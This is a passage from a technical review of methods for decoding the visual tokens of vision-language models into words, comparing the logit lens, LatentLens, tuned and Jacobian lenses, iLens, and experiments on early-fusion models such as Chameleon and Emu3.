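Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, needed much less computation. An attention head applies a matrix to the hidden state at one position and writes the result to another. They identified the heads that models use to transcribe writing in pictures and added the matrices of the top 10% into a single matrix L. Applying the logit lens to L·h instead of h gave readable words from layer 0 onwards, for objects as well as for writing. For example, a patch of cloud decoded to "cloud". If one linear map built from the model's weights can make early visual tokens readable, those tokens must already contain the information in a fairly accessible form.

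In Qwen2 with SigLIP, however, the nearest text always came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual tokens came from, and the Llama 3 models also tended to match one fixed layer. If the match with the middle layers reflected how far processing had gone, the matching text layer should rise with the visual tokens' layer. A fixed match could mean that visual tokens hardly change in these models, as the drift measurements suggest. It could also mean that text vectors at layer 16 share some component with visual tokens in general, whatever the picture shows.

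### Hub neighbours

A shared component of that kind probably caused the flaw reported in November 2026. In the first results for the released models, the two Molmo models averaged 86% and 78%, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged between 55% and 62%, and the two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, averaged only 33% to 35%. Scores also dropped sharply at some layers. Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to a few text vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image.

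Such vectors are called hubs. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, define hubness as the tendency of a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others. Hubness is a general problem in high-dimensional search. *GICDM* (2026) measured hubness in common image encoders. Even in the least affected case, ImageNet pictures encoded with DINOv2, the top 1% of points appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average point, and 10% of points appeared in no such list.

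Visual tokens are prone to matching hubs because even their nearest text vectors are often not very similar to them. At layer 16 of Llama 3 with CLIP, the similarity between a visual token and its nearest text vector clustered in two ranges, roughly 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. When every similarity is low, a small component that all visual tokens share can determine which word ranks first.

The correction standardises each dimension of the vectors before the comparison:

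zᵢ = (hᵢ − mean of dimension i) / standard deviation of dimension i

Krojer and colleagues standardized visual tokens and text vectors with their own means and standard deviations, computed from separate inputs. Subtracting the mean removes any constant offset, such as the one that turned "cat" into "dog" in the toy example of the modality gap. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a few highly variable dimensions from dominating the cosine similarity.

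With this change, interpretability in the three worst-affected models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B) stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers. The earlier low scores now seem to be mostly an artefact of the search, rather than evidence that larger models represent images less like words. Using the same judge, Feucht and colleagues had found that their lens beat the uncorrected LatentLens by 40.5 points on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and roughly matched it on the other models. Hubs may account for much of that 40.5-point gap.

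The result also bears on whether the modality gap is harmless. A harmless offset, at right angles to all the reference vectors, couldn't create hubs. In these three models, at least, visual tokens seem to share a component that points towards particular text vectors and distorts the readout. Standardisation changes both the mean and the scale of each dimension, so subtracting the mean alone would show how much of the distortion comes from an offset.

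The correction makes the comparison between lenses less even, because Krojer and colleagues applied it to LatentLens but not to the vocabulary lenses, which could have hubs of their own. They had noticed while exploring the embedding lens that uninterpretable visual tokens often shared the same nearest neighbours and tended to lie in the background. Fan and colleagues saw something similar in LLaVA-1.5, where whole clusters of visual tokens were closest to the same word fragments. Standardising the input embeddings might raise the embedding lens above 32% and narrow the gap with LatentLens. Repeating the layer comparison with standardised vectors would also show whether the fixed match with layer 16 remains.

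### Whether the descriptions matter to the model

The choice of corpus limits what LatentLens can find. Every phrase in Visual Genome describes a photograph, so every match reads like part of a caption, and a medical scan or a circuit diagram would have few suitable matches. Nouns made up 45% to 50% of the matched words, but Visual Genome is full of nouns, so this is poor evidence that visual tokens mainly represent objects. LatentLens also cannot return a good description of something people rarely write about, such as the position of a patch within the image.

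A more serious gap is that the paper reports no test of the model's behaviour. When a reviewer asked how they knew that the top five descriptions influence the model and aren't just a side effect, Krojer and colleagues answered that they don't know. They had tried deleting 30% of either the interpretable or the uninterpretable visual tokens to see which deletion harmed captions more. Some language models behaved strangely, and Krojer and colleagues judged the results too preliminary to report.

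Feucht and colleagues have come closer to such a test. They used the inverse of their matrix L to find a direction for each concept, then removed one concept from the visual tokens and added another. After they replaced "tractor" with "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to resemble a full-sized classic car, which accounted for the wheels and licence plate still in the picture. On 256 images, these edits changed the captions more effectively than edits with unembedding vectors, and left the rest of each description largely intact. This shows that some word-like directions in visual tokens affect what the model writes. It doesn't validate the LatentLens descriptions, because the directions came from attention heads and not from nearest neighbours. Krojer and colleagues suggest testing those descriptions directly by pushing visual tokens towards different neighbours and checking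 whether the caption or answer changes to match.

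## Learned translators for visual tokens

LatentLens addresses the mismatch between visual tokens and the vocabulary by using other reference vectors. Researchers can also keep the vocabulary and change the visual token with a translator, a map that converts the token to the form of a final hidden state before it is decoded. Feucht and colleagues built one such translator from attention heads, as a matrix. Other translators replace all the layers between the visual token and the output. Their results differ widely, and much of the difference seems to come from what each one is meant to reproduce.

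### Why a hidden state may need translating

The logit lens misses information that an early layer encodes in a form that later layers still have to convert. Suppose the unembedding vectors of "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the remaining layers swap the two coordinates of every hidden state. A hidden state of (1, 4) will become (4, 1) and produce "cat". The logit lens skips the swap, so it scores "cat" at 1 and "dog" at 4 and predicts "dog". Multiplying the hidden state by the swap matrix before applying the logit lens corrects the error.

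For a real model, nobody knows the right matrix in advance. If hidden states have 4,096 entries, the matrix for each layer has 16.8 million. With that many entries to set, how researchers choose them matters, because a flexible enough map could turn almost any vector into a sensible word.

### The tuned lens on visual tokens

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens, designed for text, replaces the hidden state h with

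translated state = h + Wh + b

and then applies the unembedding matrix as usual. Each layer has its own matrix W and vector b. Training adjusts them to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final output distribution and the distribution decoded from the translated state. On paper this suits visual tokens well, since W can convert directions and b can cancel a component that all visual tokens share.

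Krojer and colleagues used the tuned lens to check whether the logit lens scored low only because it lacked a translator. They trained one translator per layer on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images, using only image positions. W started at zero, so the tuned lens was initially identical to the logit lens, and a penalty on large weights pulled it back toward zero. They tested the three model pairs on which the logit lens had done worst and the one on which it had done best, using the same GPT-5 judge as before.

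| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

Training the translators raised the average score by 1.8 points on one pair, which could easily be noise with 100 patches per layer, and lowered it on the other three. In OLMo, the tuned lens improved the early layers, where translation should help most, but the score fell by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31, where the logit lens had already worked well.

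The training target may explain this, though Krojer and colleagues did not test this explanation. The tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final output at the same position. That target makes sense for text, but the model's training loss never scored its output at image positions. Suppose that cat patches decode to "cat" at layer 24, and that the last layers then turn them into an output where a comma is the most likely token. The best possible translator for layer 24 would return a comma, so better training would make the readout worse.

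Neo and colleagues' results are consistent with this account, since in LLaVA-1.5 the best layer for reading object names came, on average, well before the last one. The main rival explanation is that the tuned lens was poorly fitted. Krojer and colleagues report how readable the translated tokens were, but not how closely their distributions matched the final ones. Having the judge score the model's actual final outputs at the same 100 patches would help to decide between the two explanations. If those outputs scored as badly as the tuned lens did at layer 24, the lens's low score would be due to the target it was trained to match.

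### The Jacobian lens

A translator for images would ideally target something that training shaped, such as the words of the answer. The Jacobian lens partly does this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the lens to study text processing in Anthropic's Claude models.

Take the hidden state h at some layer and position t, and add a small change δ to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden state at position t and at every later position. For a small enough δ, the effect at position t′ is roughly linear:

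change in final state at t′ ≈ J δ, where J = ∂(final state at t′) / ∂h

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th entry of the final state for each unit of change in the j-th entry of h.

At the position itself, the final state equals h plus everything the later layers add, so

J = I + ∂(later additions) / ∂h

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Dropping the second term gives the logit lens. At a later position there is no I, because h is never added directly to the hidden states of other positions. Its influence arrives only through attention.

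A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a hidden state generally does with the use that this particular prompt makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average J over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text. This gives one matrix J̄ per layer, and the readout is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J̄h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and softmax converts the scores to probabilities.

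The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both multiply h by a matrix, but they can return different words. If a prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the model may represent "Mars" partway through, before outputting "red". A tuned lens is trained to predict the output from such hidden states, so it can return "red" while the model still represents "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to "skip ahead" like this. The Jacobian lens measures which words the hidden state would make more likely, on average over many contexts, including words that come much later.

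This makes the Jacobian lens attractive for visual tokens. A token covering a cat's ear can raise the probability of "cat" in a caption 500 positions later, even if the model's output at the ear token is a comma. The Jacobian lens can register that effect, while the tuned lens has to reproduce the comma.

There is good evidence that, on text, the lens finds directions the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, they swapped the chosen item's lens direction for another item's at all positions. The new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials.

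Three features of the original lens could still cause problems with images. First, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over text, so the matrix J̄ may describe what happens to image patches less well than what happens to words. Second, the derivation concerns small changes, but the readout multiplies the whole hidden state by J̄. Third, the lens has no equivalent of the tuned lens's bias term b, so any component common to all visual tokens is multiplied by J̄ along with the content and can determine the top words.

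### Adapting the Jacobian lens to images

To address these problems, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, estimate the lens's matrices from examples that each contain an image, a question and an answer, instead of plain text.

In such examples, visual tokens greatly outnumber words. If a prompt has 576 image positions, 50 text positions and 14 template positions, which hold the markers that format the conversation, a plain average gives the image positions 90% of the weight. Huang and Wang average within each of the three groups first and then across the groups, so each counts for a third:

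J̄ = average over examples of ⅓ Σ over groups [ average over positions p in the group of Σ over text positions q ≥ p of ∂(final state at q) / ∂h at p ]

The inner sum runs only over text positions. Huang and Wang leave out image positions as targets because the model produces no output there and there are so many that they would outweigh the effects on text. This removes the target that may have made the tuned lens work poorly.

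The equal weighting is harder to justify for reading visual tokens. Two thirds of the weight in the matrix comes from hidden states at text and template positions, which the network may process quite differently from those at image positions. Comparing this lens with one estimated from image positions alone, using the same text targets, would show whether equal weighting makes it worse at reading visual tokens.

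Even with these changes, the same vocabulary items kept appearing near the top for different images, while the name of the pictured object ranked far below them. Huang and Wang attribute this to a large component that the hidden states of all images share. Before applying the lens, they subtract the average hidden state for a set of ordinary photographs:

score of w = u(w) · Norm(J̄(h − μ))

Here μ is that average and u(w) is the unembedding vector of item w. Centring has the same purpose as the standardisation that removed hub neighbours from LatentLens, and it is further evidence that the shared component of visual tokens isn't orthogonal to the vocabulary. A centred lens describes how an image differs from the reference photographs, so if most of those contain people, "person" may rank lower than it should.

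Huang and Wang built a second lens that starts in the vision encoder. They compute its derivatives through the projector and the entire language model, so it can assign vocabulary items to a patch the language model has never processed. They report that object, colour and material are readable in the encoder at a fine spatial scale. In a model they tracked during training, concepts became readable early, but the model learned only later to make the concept a question asked about more prominent.

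### A dog on grass in a very large model

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) report the most striking difference between the two lenses on a single picture. They connected the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They froze both and trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters.

They wanted to know whether the language model assembles concepts from simple visual features over its 78 layers, or whether the encoder and projector supply them already formed. For a photograph of a dog on grass, they compared the scores of "dog" and "grass" at every patch and layer. With the logit lens, "grass" scored higher at every patch in the early layers, and "dog" began to score higher on the dog patches only in the middle layers. With a Jacobian lens, "dog" scored higher on the dog patches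 from layer 12, according to the main text, or from "the first layers", according to the figure caption. "Grass" scored higher on 70% to 90% of the grass patches throughout the layers. The grass labels came from a rule based on colour, but a control with object masks showed the same pattern.

Lee and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the projector's output to separate object patches from background. Its AUC was 0.96, meaning that a random object patch scores higher than a random background patch 96% of the time. No layer of the language model improved on this by more than 0.03. They conclude that the projector's output already contains the concepts and that the language model translates them into its vocabulary.

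The classifier supports this conclusion better than the lens does. If "dog" becomes readable at layer 12, twelve layers may already have contributed to it. Those layers evidently change the visual tokens a good deal, because the cosine similarity between the average visual token and the average text token rises from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12. But separating an object from its background is much easier than naming it. A classifier could separate the two by sharpness or texture, without any information that the object is a dog. A classifier trained to tell dogs from cats and foxes at the projector's output would be a better test.

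Comparing two words is also easier for a lens than finding the right word among tens of thousands. On a patch showing a dog, a lens can score "dog" above "grass" while scoring thousands of other vocabulary items above both.

### Using the model's own layers as the translator

All the lenses so far replace the remaining layers with a single matrix, or with nothing. The iLens method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues keeps the layers and removes only the other positions. Once attention can reach only the position itself, its weight there is exactly 1 and the comparisons between positions stop mattering. Each attention step reduces to a fixed linear map of the normalised hidden state. The feed-forward steps run as normal, so the translator is nonlinear and needs no training. Starting from v = h, each remaining layer computes

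u = v + a · Attention(Norm(v))

next v = u + a · FeedForward(Norm(u))

The factor a is 1 for the first 80% of the model's depth and then falls steadily to 0.01 at the last layer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues added it because late layers push hidden states towards the next word. Leaving those layers at full strength often made concept recovery worse, including on several of the visual tasks. On two text tasks, it improved next-word prediction but worsened recovery of the intended concept. This supports the explanation above for the tuned lens, since it shows that the end of the network can obscure concepts that were readable earlier.

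iLens was compared with the logit lens, the embedding lens, the Jacobian lens and Patchscopes on 14 vision-capable models. Patchscopes also runs the model's own layers, but the inserted hidden state can draw on the other words of its new prompt, so the result depends on that prompt's wording and may contain information that wasn't in the visual token. The tuned lens was left out because its target is the next word.

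The five visual tasks, with 50 examples each, cover the shape and colour of objects in CLEVR (computer-generated scenes of simple solids), object names in COCO photographs, and attributes (such as "tall") and actions (such as "hold") from Visual Genome. The model receives a general instruction to describe the scene, then the image. The main measure, Pass@10, counts a success at a given layer if any visual token on the object has the target word among its ten highest-scoring items, then averages over the layers. The figures below are also averaged over the five tasks.

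| Model | Logit lens | Embedding lens | Jacobian lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.1% | 4.1% | 13.3% | 25.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.6% | 23.5% | 38.8% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.9% | 3.1% | 38.5% | 31.6% | 56.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 10.3% | 38.7% | 43.5% | 63.3% |
| Show-o2-7B | 15.8% | 26.5% | 47.6% | 54.4% | 79.0% |

Across all 14 models, iLens averaged 56.6% and the Jacobian lens 31.2%. The target word first appeared 31% of the way through the network with iLens and 63% with the Jacobian lens, counting words that never appeared as 100%. iLens led Patchscopes by only about 3 points on Qwen3.5-9B, and Patchscopes scored higher on at least one of the other models, 57.9% to 52.9%.

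The Jacobian lens outperformed the logit lens on four of the models in the table but did worse on Qwen3-VL-8B. Banayeeanzade and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens without first subtracting an average visual token. Huang and Wang's findings about the shared component suggest that this may have hurt its performance, so a centred version would be a fairer comparison for iLens.

The gap also narrows when the lenses are compared by confidence, which is the probability a lens gives to the target word, averaged over all of an object's patches. Across the 14 models, confidence was 6.1% for iLens, 4.0% for the Jacobian lens and 2.4% for the logit lens. For COCO objects in Qwen3.5-27B, the Jacobian lens was ahead of iLens, with 7.0% against 4.6%. Pass@10 counts a success if a lens finds the word at a single token, so iLens's advantage may come partly from producing at least one hit per object rather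 than from reading the typical patch better.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens reached 77.6% for shapes, 59.3% for colours, 77.1% for objects, 40.4% for attributes and 18.9% for actions. The shape score needs the most caution because CLEVR contains only cubes, spheres and cylinders. A lens that listed all three words for every object would score 100% without distinguishing any of them. The instruction for these scenes also mentions shape and colour before the image appears. The object score is much stronger evidence because COCO has 80 categories, too many to fit in a list of ten. For objects, the logit lens reached 38.8% and Patchscopes 51.9%.

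Banayeeanzade and colleagues also used the isolated path to edit hidden states, such as changing a red cube into a blue sphere in the model's description. In OmniGen2, a model that both interprets and generates images, these edits shifted the top answer far more than edits based on the other lenses. But the researchers computed each edit from its predicted effect on the answer, at the end of the prompt. The edits' success therefore shows that the visual tokens influence the answer, but is weaker evidence about whether the words decoded at each patch were correct.

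### Checking that the translator doesn't supply the meaning

A map with 4,096 inputs can send up to 4,097 vectors to any chosen outputs, as long as none of the vectors is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights. COCO has only 80 categories, so a translator trained on labelled patches could learn the average visual token for each category and attach the right name to it, even if visual tokens were unrelated to word vectors. It would then pass a test on new photographs of the same 80 categories, provided patches from different categories were distinguishable, because the labels would supply the words.

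To test whether the match with the vocabulary comes from the training labels, one could train the same translator on scrambled names, with zebra patches labelled "butter" and bicycle patches labelled "Tuesday". If it did as well on new images as the translator trained on the correct names, the match would come from the labels. If the correct names were much easier to learn, the visual tokens must already have been organised somewhat like the words.

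A stricter test is to hold out a concept, for example by removing every zebra from the images and text used to fit the translator, and then check whether zebra patches decode to "zebra". They should if the translator has learned a general change of coordinates rather than a list of categories, which could not extend to new concepts. Feucht and colleagues' matrix passes a version of this test, because it decoded pictures of objects even though they chose its attention heads for transcribing written words.

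Generalisation can be hard even between words, as Lee and colleagues' method of initialising their projectors shows. They adapted Kimi's projector to each new language model with an affine map, which they fitted to the input embeddings of 95,369 vocabulary items that both models share. For the Qwen3 models, the mapped embeddings in the validation data had cosine similarities of only 0.36 to 0.50 with the correct ones, so the map gave the projector only a rough starting direction, which training then refined. A similar map from images to words deserves at least as much suspicion as this one until it has worked on concepts outside its training data.

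Translators that use no labels can still score well by returning common words, so they need the same shuffled control as LatentLens. This control scores the words from one image against the labels of another. For CLEVR, the second object should have a different shape, or a third of the pairs would match by chance. If iLens scored 77% with the right image and 60% with the wrong one, only the 17-point difference would reflect the image. The same control would make scores for the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and LatentLens comparable, since each has its own bias towards certain words.

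Running the model's own layers could also add information that the visual token did not contain, and neither control would detect this. The feed-forward steps store associations, so they might turn a hidden state that represents handlebars into the word "bicycle". That word would be correct for the picture and would disappear when the images were shuffled. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect using text, where the input is known. They could pass the hidden state of the word "handlebars" through iLens, starting at an early layer, and record how often "bicycle" appears in the top ten.

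## Models trained on images and text from the start

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from adapter-based models. Their projectors had to map images into a space the language model had already learned from text, so some likeness to words is unsurprising. Image and word vectors stay further apart in Chameleon and Emu3, even though each network learned from images and text together from the start. These are the two early-fusion models that researchers have compared most directly with adapter-based ones. In both, much of an image's content reaches the text through a single marker placed after the image.

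### Codes, patches and encoders

Chameleon, from Meta, represents images as discrete codes. Chameleon's image tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 codes, each chosen from a codebook of 8,192 (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, *MoMa*, 2024). These codes are part of the model's 65,536-item vocabulary. Chameleon learned to predict the next item, whether a piece of a word or an image code, in about 10 trillion items of mixed text and images, so it can also produce images. It generates 1,024 codes, which a separate detokenizer converts into an image (*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, 2024).

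Each code covers about 16 by 16 pixels. Choosing one of 8,192 codes takes 13 bits, so the whole picture enters the network as 13,312 bits, or less than two kilobytes.

Other models have no vision encoder and project image patches directly into the language model. Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified uses a linear projection to produce 280 visual tokens. *EVEv2* (2025) lists Fuyu, EVE, Mono-InternVL and Chameleon as encoder-free models, although Chameleon has a learned image tokenizer. Encoder-free models are not necessarily trained on images from the start, because developers can also attach a linear projection to a language model already trained on text.

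Chameleon is a poor test case in one respect because it scores low on MMBench, a benchmark of image understanding. *EVEv2* reports a score of 31.1 for the 7B version, compared with 64.3 for LLaVA-1.5 and 52.3 for EVE. If Chameleon's visual tokens decode badly, the reason may be that the model understands images poorly.

### Why a shared vocabulary doesn't turn codes into words

Chameleon's visual tokens are literally part of its vocabulary. Each one enters the model as a row of the input embedding matrix, so the embedding lens would return the token's own code with a cosine similarity of 1. That result wouldn't help a reader interpret the picture, because the code is an arbitrary number. It would be more useful to know whether the code's row also lies near the row for a word such as "fur".

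The training loss doesn't require an image code and a related word to have similar rows in the embedding table. The two rows start as unrelated random vectors, and training adjusts each one according to what it helps the model predict. An image code mostly helps predict neighbouring codes, and a word mostly helps predict neighbouring words. When images have captions, connecting the two can improve prediction, but attention can connect them without similar rows. Many codes also have no obvious matching word. The tokenizer's codes were learned for reconstructing images, so one code might be used for fur, carpet and dry grass.

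The loss also treats image positions differently. LLaVA's training never scores the model's output there, while Chameleon's has a correct answer at each of them, the next image code:

loss at an image position = − log p(next code)

The slope of this loss with respect to the score of any other item w is p(w), the model's probability for that item. If "cat" has a probability of 5% on a patch of a cat, training pushes its score down, even though the word fits the picture. By the last layer, nearly all the probability should therefore go to image codes. Near that layer, a logit lens should return mostly codes in both Emu3 and Chameleon, and a judge looking for fitting words would mark every code as a failure.

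This argument is much weaker for the middle layers. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3, which was trained mostly on English, passes through English-like representations when it processes Chinese. After layer 17, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself, until the order reversed around layer 31. Image codes could pass through word-like representations in a similar way.

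### Direct tests on Chameleon

Wu and colleagues ran the logit lens on Chameleon-7B and a 7B LLaVA model, using 1,000 COCO images. At each patch they added up the probabilities of the nouns in the image's caption, then averaged over all patches. In both models, this average was higher for the correct caption than for an unrelated one.

A stricter test labeled individual patches, using an object's label only if the object covered more than half of the patch. In LLaVA, the correct label scored far above a randomly chosen one. In Chameleon, it scored higher at only one middle layer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chameleon's image positions contain some word-like information about the scene, but the test found little evidence that a patch decodes to what it shows.

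Both tests compare words only with other words, so they could succeed even if every word scored far below every image code. Wu and colleagues compared English with Chinese but did not run the same comparison for images, because they said the vocabulary has no items for them. That is true of LLaVA, but Chameleon's vocabulary includes image codes, so one could compare "cat" with the next image code at every layer. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, or any logit-lens test of Emu3's image positions.

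Wu and colleagues also tested whether Chameleon can use a word's vector in place of an image. They showed it pictures containing two colours. At the positions for one of the colours, they replaced the hidden states with the unembedding vector of a new colour word minus that of the old one. When asked which two colours the picture contained, Chameleon reliably named the new colour. The unedited colour serves as a control, because a vector that only made the model more likely to say the new word should have affected the answer for both colours.

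The experiment covered 48 cases and four colours, and it overwrote the picture's own hidden states. It shows that Chameleon can use a word's output vector as a description of part of an image. The experiment didn't test whether Chameleon produces similar vectors when it processes an ordinary photograph, and the weak result for patch labels suggests that Chameleon mostly doesn't.

### How far apart images and words stay

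In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3 with four models that started from pretrained language models, including LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which is newer than LLaVA-1.5 and built on Qwen2-7B. Using 10,000 captioned images from Flickr30k, they measured the median cosine similarity between hidden states at image and text positions. They also clustered the hidden states and computed a homogeneity score, which is 1 when every cluster contains only image positions or only text positions.

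| Model | Image–text similarity, early layers | Image–text similarity, last layers | Homogeneity, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B and 34B | Below 0.10 | Below 0.10 | 1 |
| Emu3 | About 0.2 | About 0 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | About 0.2 | About 0.5 | About 0.6 |

These figures show a wide modality gap, but the toy example of an orthogonal offset showed that a gap alone does not rule out reading image positions as words. A large constant offset could by itself put images and text in separate clusters. Wu and colleagues found that Chameleon's hidden states for an image were more similar to those for its own caption than to those for other captions, so images and text share some organisation despite the gap.

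In Emu3, the change in similarity between image and text vectors across layers is more informative than the level of similarity. The vectors start out about as similar as in LLaVA-OneVision and then become less similar. We would expect this if the late layers prepare image positions to output image codes and text positions to output words.

### The marker after the image

A special token marks the end of each image. It comes after all the image codes, so it can attend to the whole image, and when a caption follows, it is the first position from which the model must predict a word. This makes it a convenient place to collect the information needed for the caption.

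To test whether it has this role, Serra and colleagues gave the models 10,000 ImageNet pictures of 100 kinds of animal, each followed by "This animal is a". They measured how the text positions divided their attention among the image positions and the marker. For each position, they also found each picture's 30 nearest neighbours by hidden state and computed the share that show the same kind of animal. This overlap score would be about 0.01 by chance, because the 100 kinds are equally common.

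| Model | Marker's share of attention to the image | Overlap at the marker | Overlap at ordinary image positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 40–50% in layers 2–6, at least 15–20% in the second half | Above 0.4 | Declines after layer 10 |
| Emu3 | Over 30–40% after layer 10 | Above 0.25 | Declines after layer 10 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10–20% up to layer 13, then below 10% | About 0.2, later below 0.1 | Above 0.4 throughout |

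Choosing a position by attention alone would have given the wrong one in Chameleon. The last image code receives 66% to 86% of the attention in the middle and final layers, but its overlap score is near zero, much like the attention sinks in LLaVA-1.5.

The score measures how much information a position carries about the main subject of the picture. CLIP-style encoders spread this information across all their patches. The low scores at ordinary image positions therefore don't show that those positions carry little information about their own patches. A patch of grass beside a cow could decode perfectly to "grass" and still have few neighbours from other pictures of cows.

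Serra and colleagues then prevented text positions from attending to the marker. In a second condition, they blocked the text from attending to everything in the image before the marker, but not to the marker itself. They scored captions on COCO and answers on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

| Model | Captions: normal | Marker blocked | Image blocked | Questions: normal | Marker blocked | Image blocked |
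|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Janus | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| VILA-U | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

When only the marker is available, Chameleon keeps more than half of its caption score, while LLaVA-OneVision loses nearly all of its score. Blocking the marker in Chameleon-34B lowers the caption score from 0.47 to 0.01. Emu3 depends less on the marker and keeps about half of its caption score without it. On questions, Emu3 loses more when the image is blocked than when the marker is, so "narrow gate" describes Chameleon better than Emu3. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the version of Emu3 they tested, because the released models specialised in either generating images or understanding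 them.

Blocking a position that normally receives so much attention may disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the image. Chameleon-7B's score of 0.25 on questions suggests that this happened to some extent, because it is lower than the 0.39 that VILA-U scores with almost no image information.

A swap experiment avoids this problem because it leaves attention intact. Serra and colleagues took the marker's hidden state from a picture of one animal, such as a great grey owl, and inserted it while the model processed a picture of another, such as a flamingo. When they made the swap about a third of the way through the network or later, the inserted animal became more probable than the pictured one in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The swap had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. The Chameleon result is the strongest evidence that the marker's content determines the model's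 output about a picture.

With suitable training, the model can still draw on the image codes directly when it produces text. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding the marker from the text. Both models then performed close to their normal level without the marker, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left them dependent on it. The hidden states at image positions must therefore contain usable information about the picture or be able to acquire it with little training.

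In Chameleon, the end-of-image marker is the obvious place to look for words with a logit lens. Text usually follows the marker, so word predictions there would not compete with predictions of the next image code. But the lens would give one description of the whole image rather than one for each patch.

### Which difference between the models matters

Chameleon and Emu3 differ from LLaVA-OneVision in at least four ways: they were trained from scratch, their image tokenizers were not trained to match text, they represent images as discrete codes, and their training loss includes image outputs. Janus and VILA-U help separate the effects of these differences because both generate images but started from pretrained language models.

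| Model | Starting language model | Visual tokens used for questions | Loss on image outputs | Main route from image to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | None | Codes for local appearance | Yes | The marker |
| Emu3 | None | Codes for local appearance | Yes | The marker, in part |
| VILA-U | LLaMA-2-7B | Discrete codes from a text-aligned encoder | Yes | Many visual tokens |
| Janus | DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B | Continuous vectors from a text-aligned encoder | Yes, in a separate pathway | Many visual tokens |
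| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | Continuous vectors from a text-aligned encoder | No | Many visual tokens |

VILA-U is the most informative case because it shows that discrete codes and an image loss aren't enough to keep images and words apart, though they may contribute alongside something else. The model uses discrete codes and learns to predict them, but its image and text vectors become more similar with depth, and blocking the marker does no harm. Janus is weaker evidence about the image loss because it has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, so the visual tokens it uses to answer questions aren't the ones it learns to predict.

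Results from Show-o2-7B, another model that both interprets and generates images, support the same conclusion. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the name of a COCO object among the top ten items 39% of the time with the embedding lens and 96% with iLens, compared with 11% and 77% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which only outputs text. A model can therefore learn to generate images and still have visual tokens that decode well. The researchers tested Show-o2 through its image-understanding pathway, so the results provide little evidence about image positions during generation.

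Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch without a text-aligned encoder. VILA-U and Janus differ from them in both respects, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two factors. Serra and colleagues suggest that these factors and the image loss act together. That fits the results, but five or six models are too few to establish it, and the models also differ in size and training data.

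Testing a pretrained language model that uses appearance codes would help distinguish the effect of the codes from that of training from scratch. One such model is Liquid, whose developers fine-tuned a language model on codes from Chameleon's image tokenizer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Liquid for other purposes in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. If Liquid also relied on the marker, the codes would be the more likely cause. If it behaved like VILA-U, the more likely cause would be training from scratch. Testing a network trained from scratch on vectors from a text-aligned encoder would complete the comparison.

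### The modality direction in Chameleon

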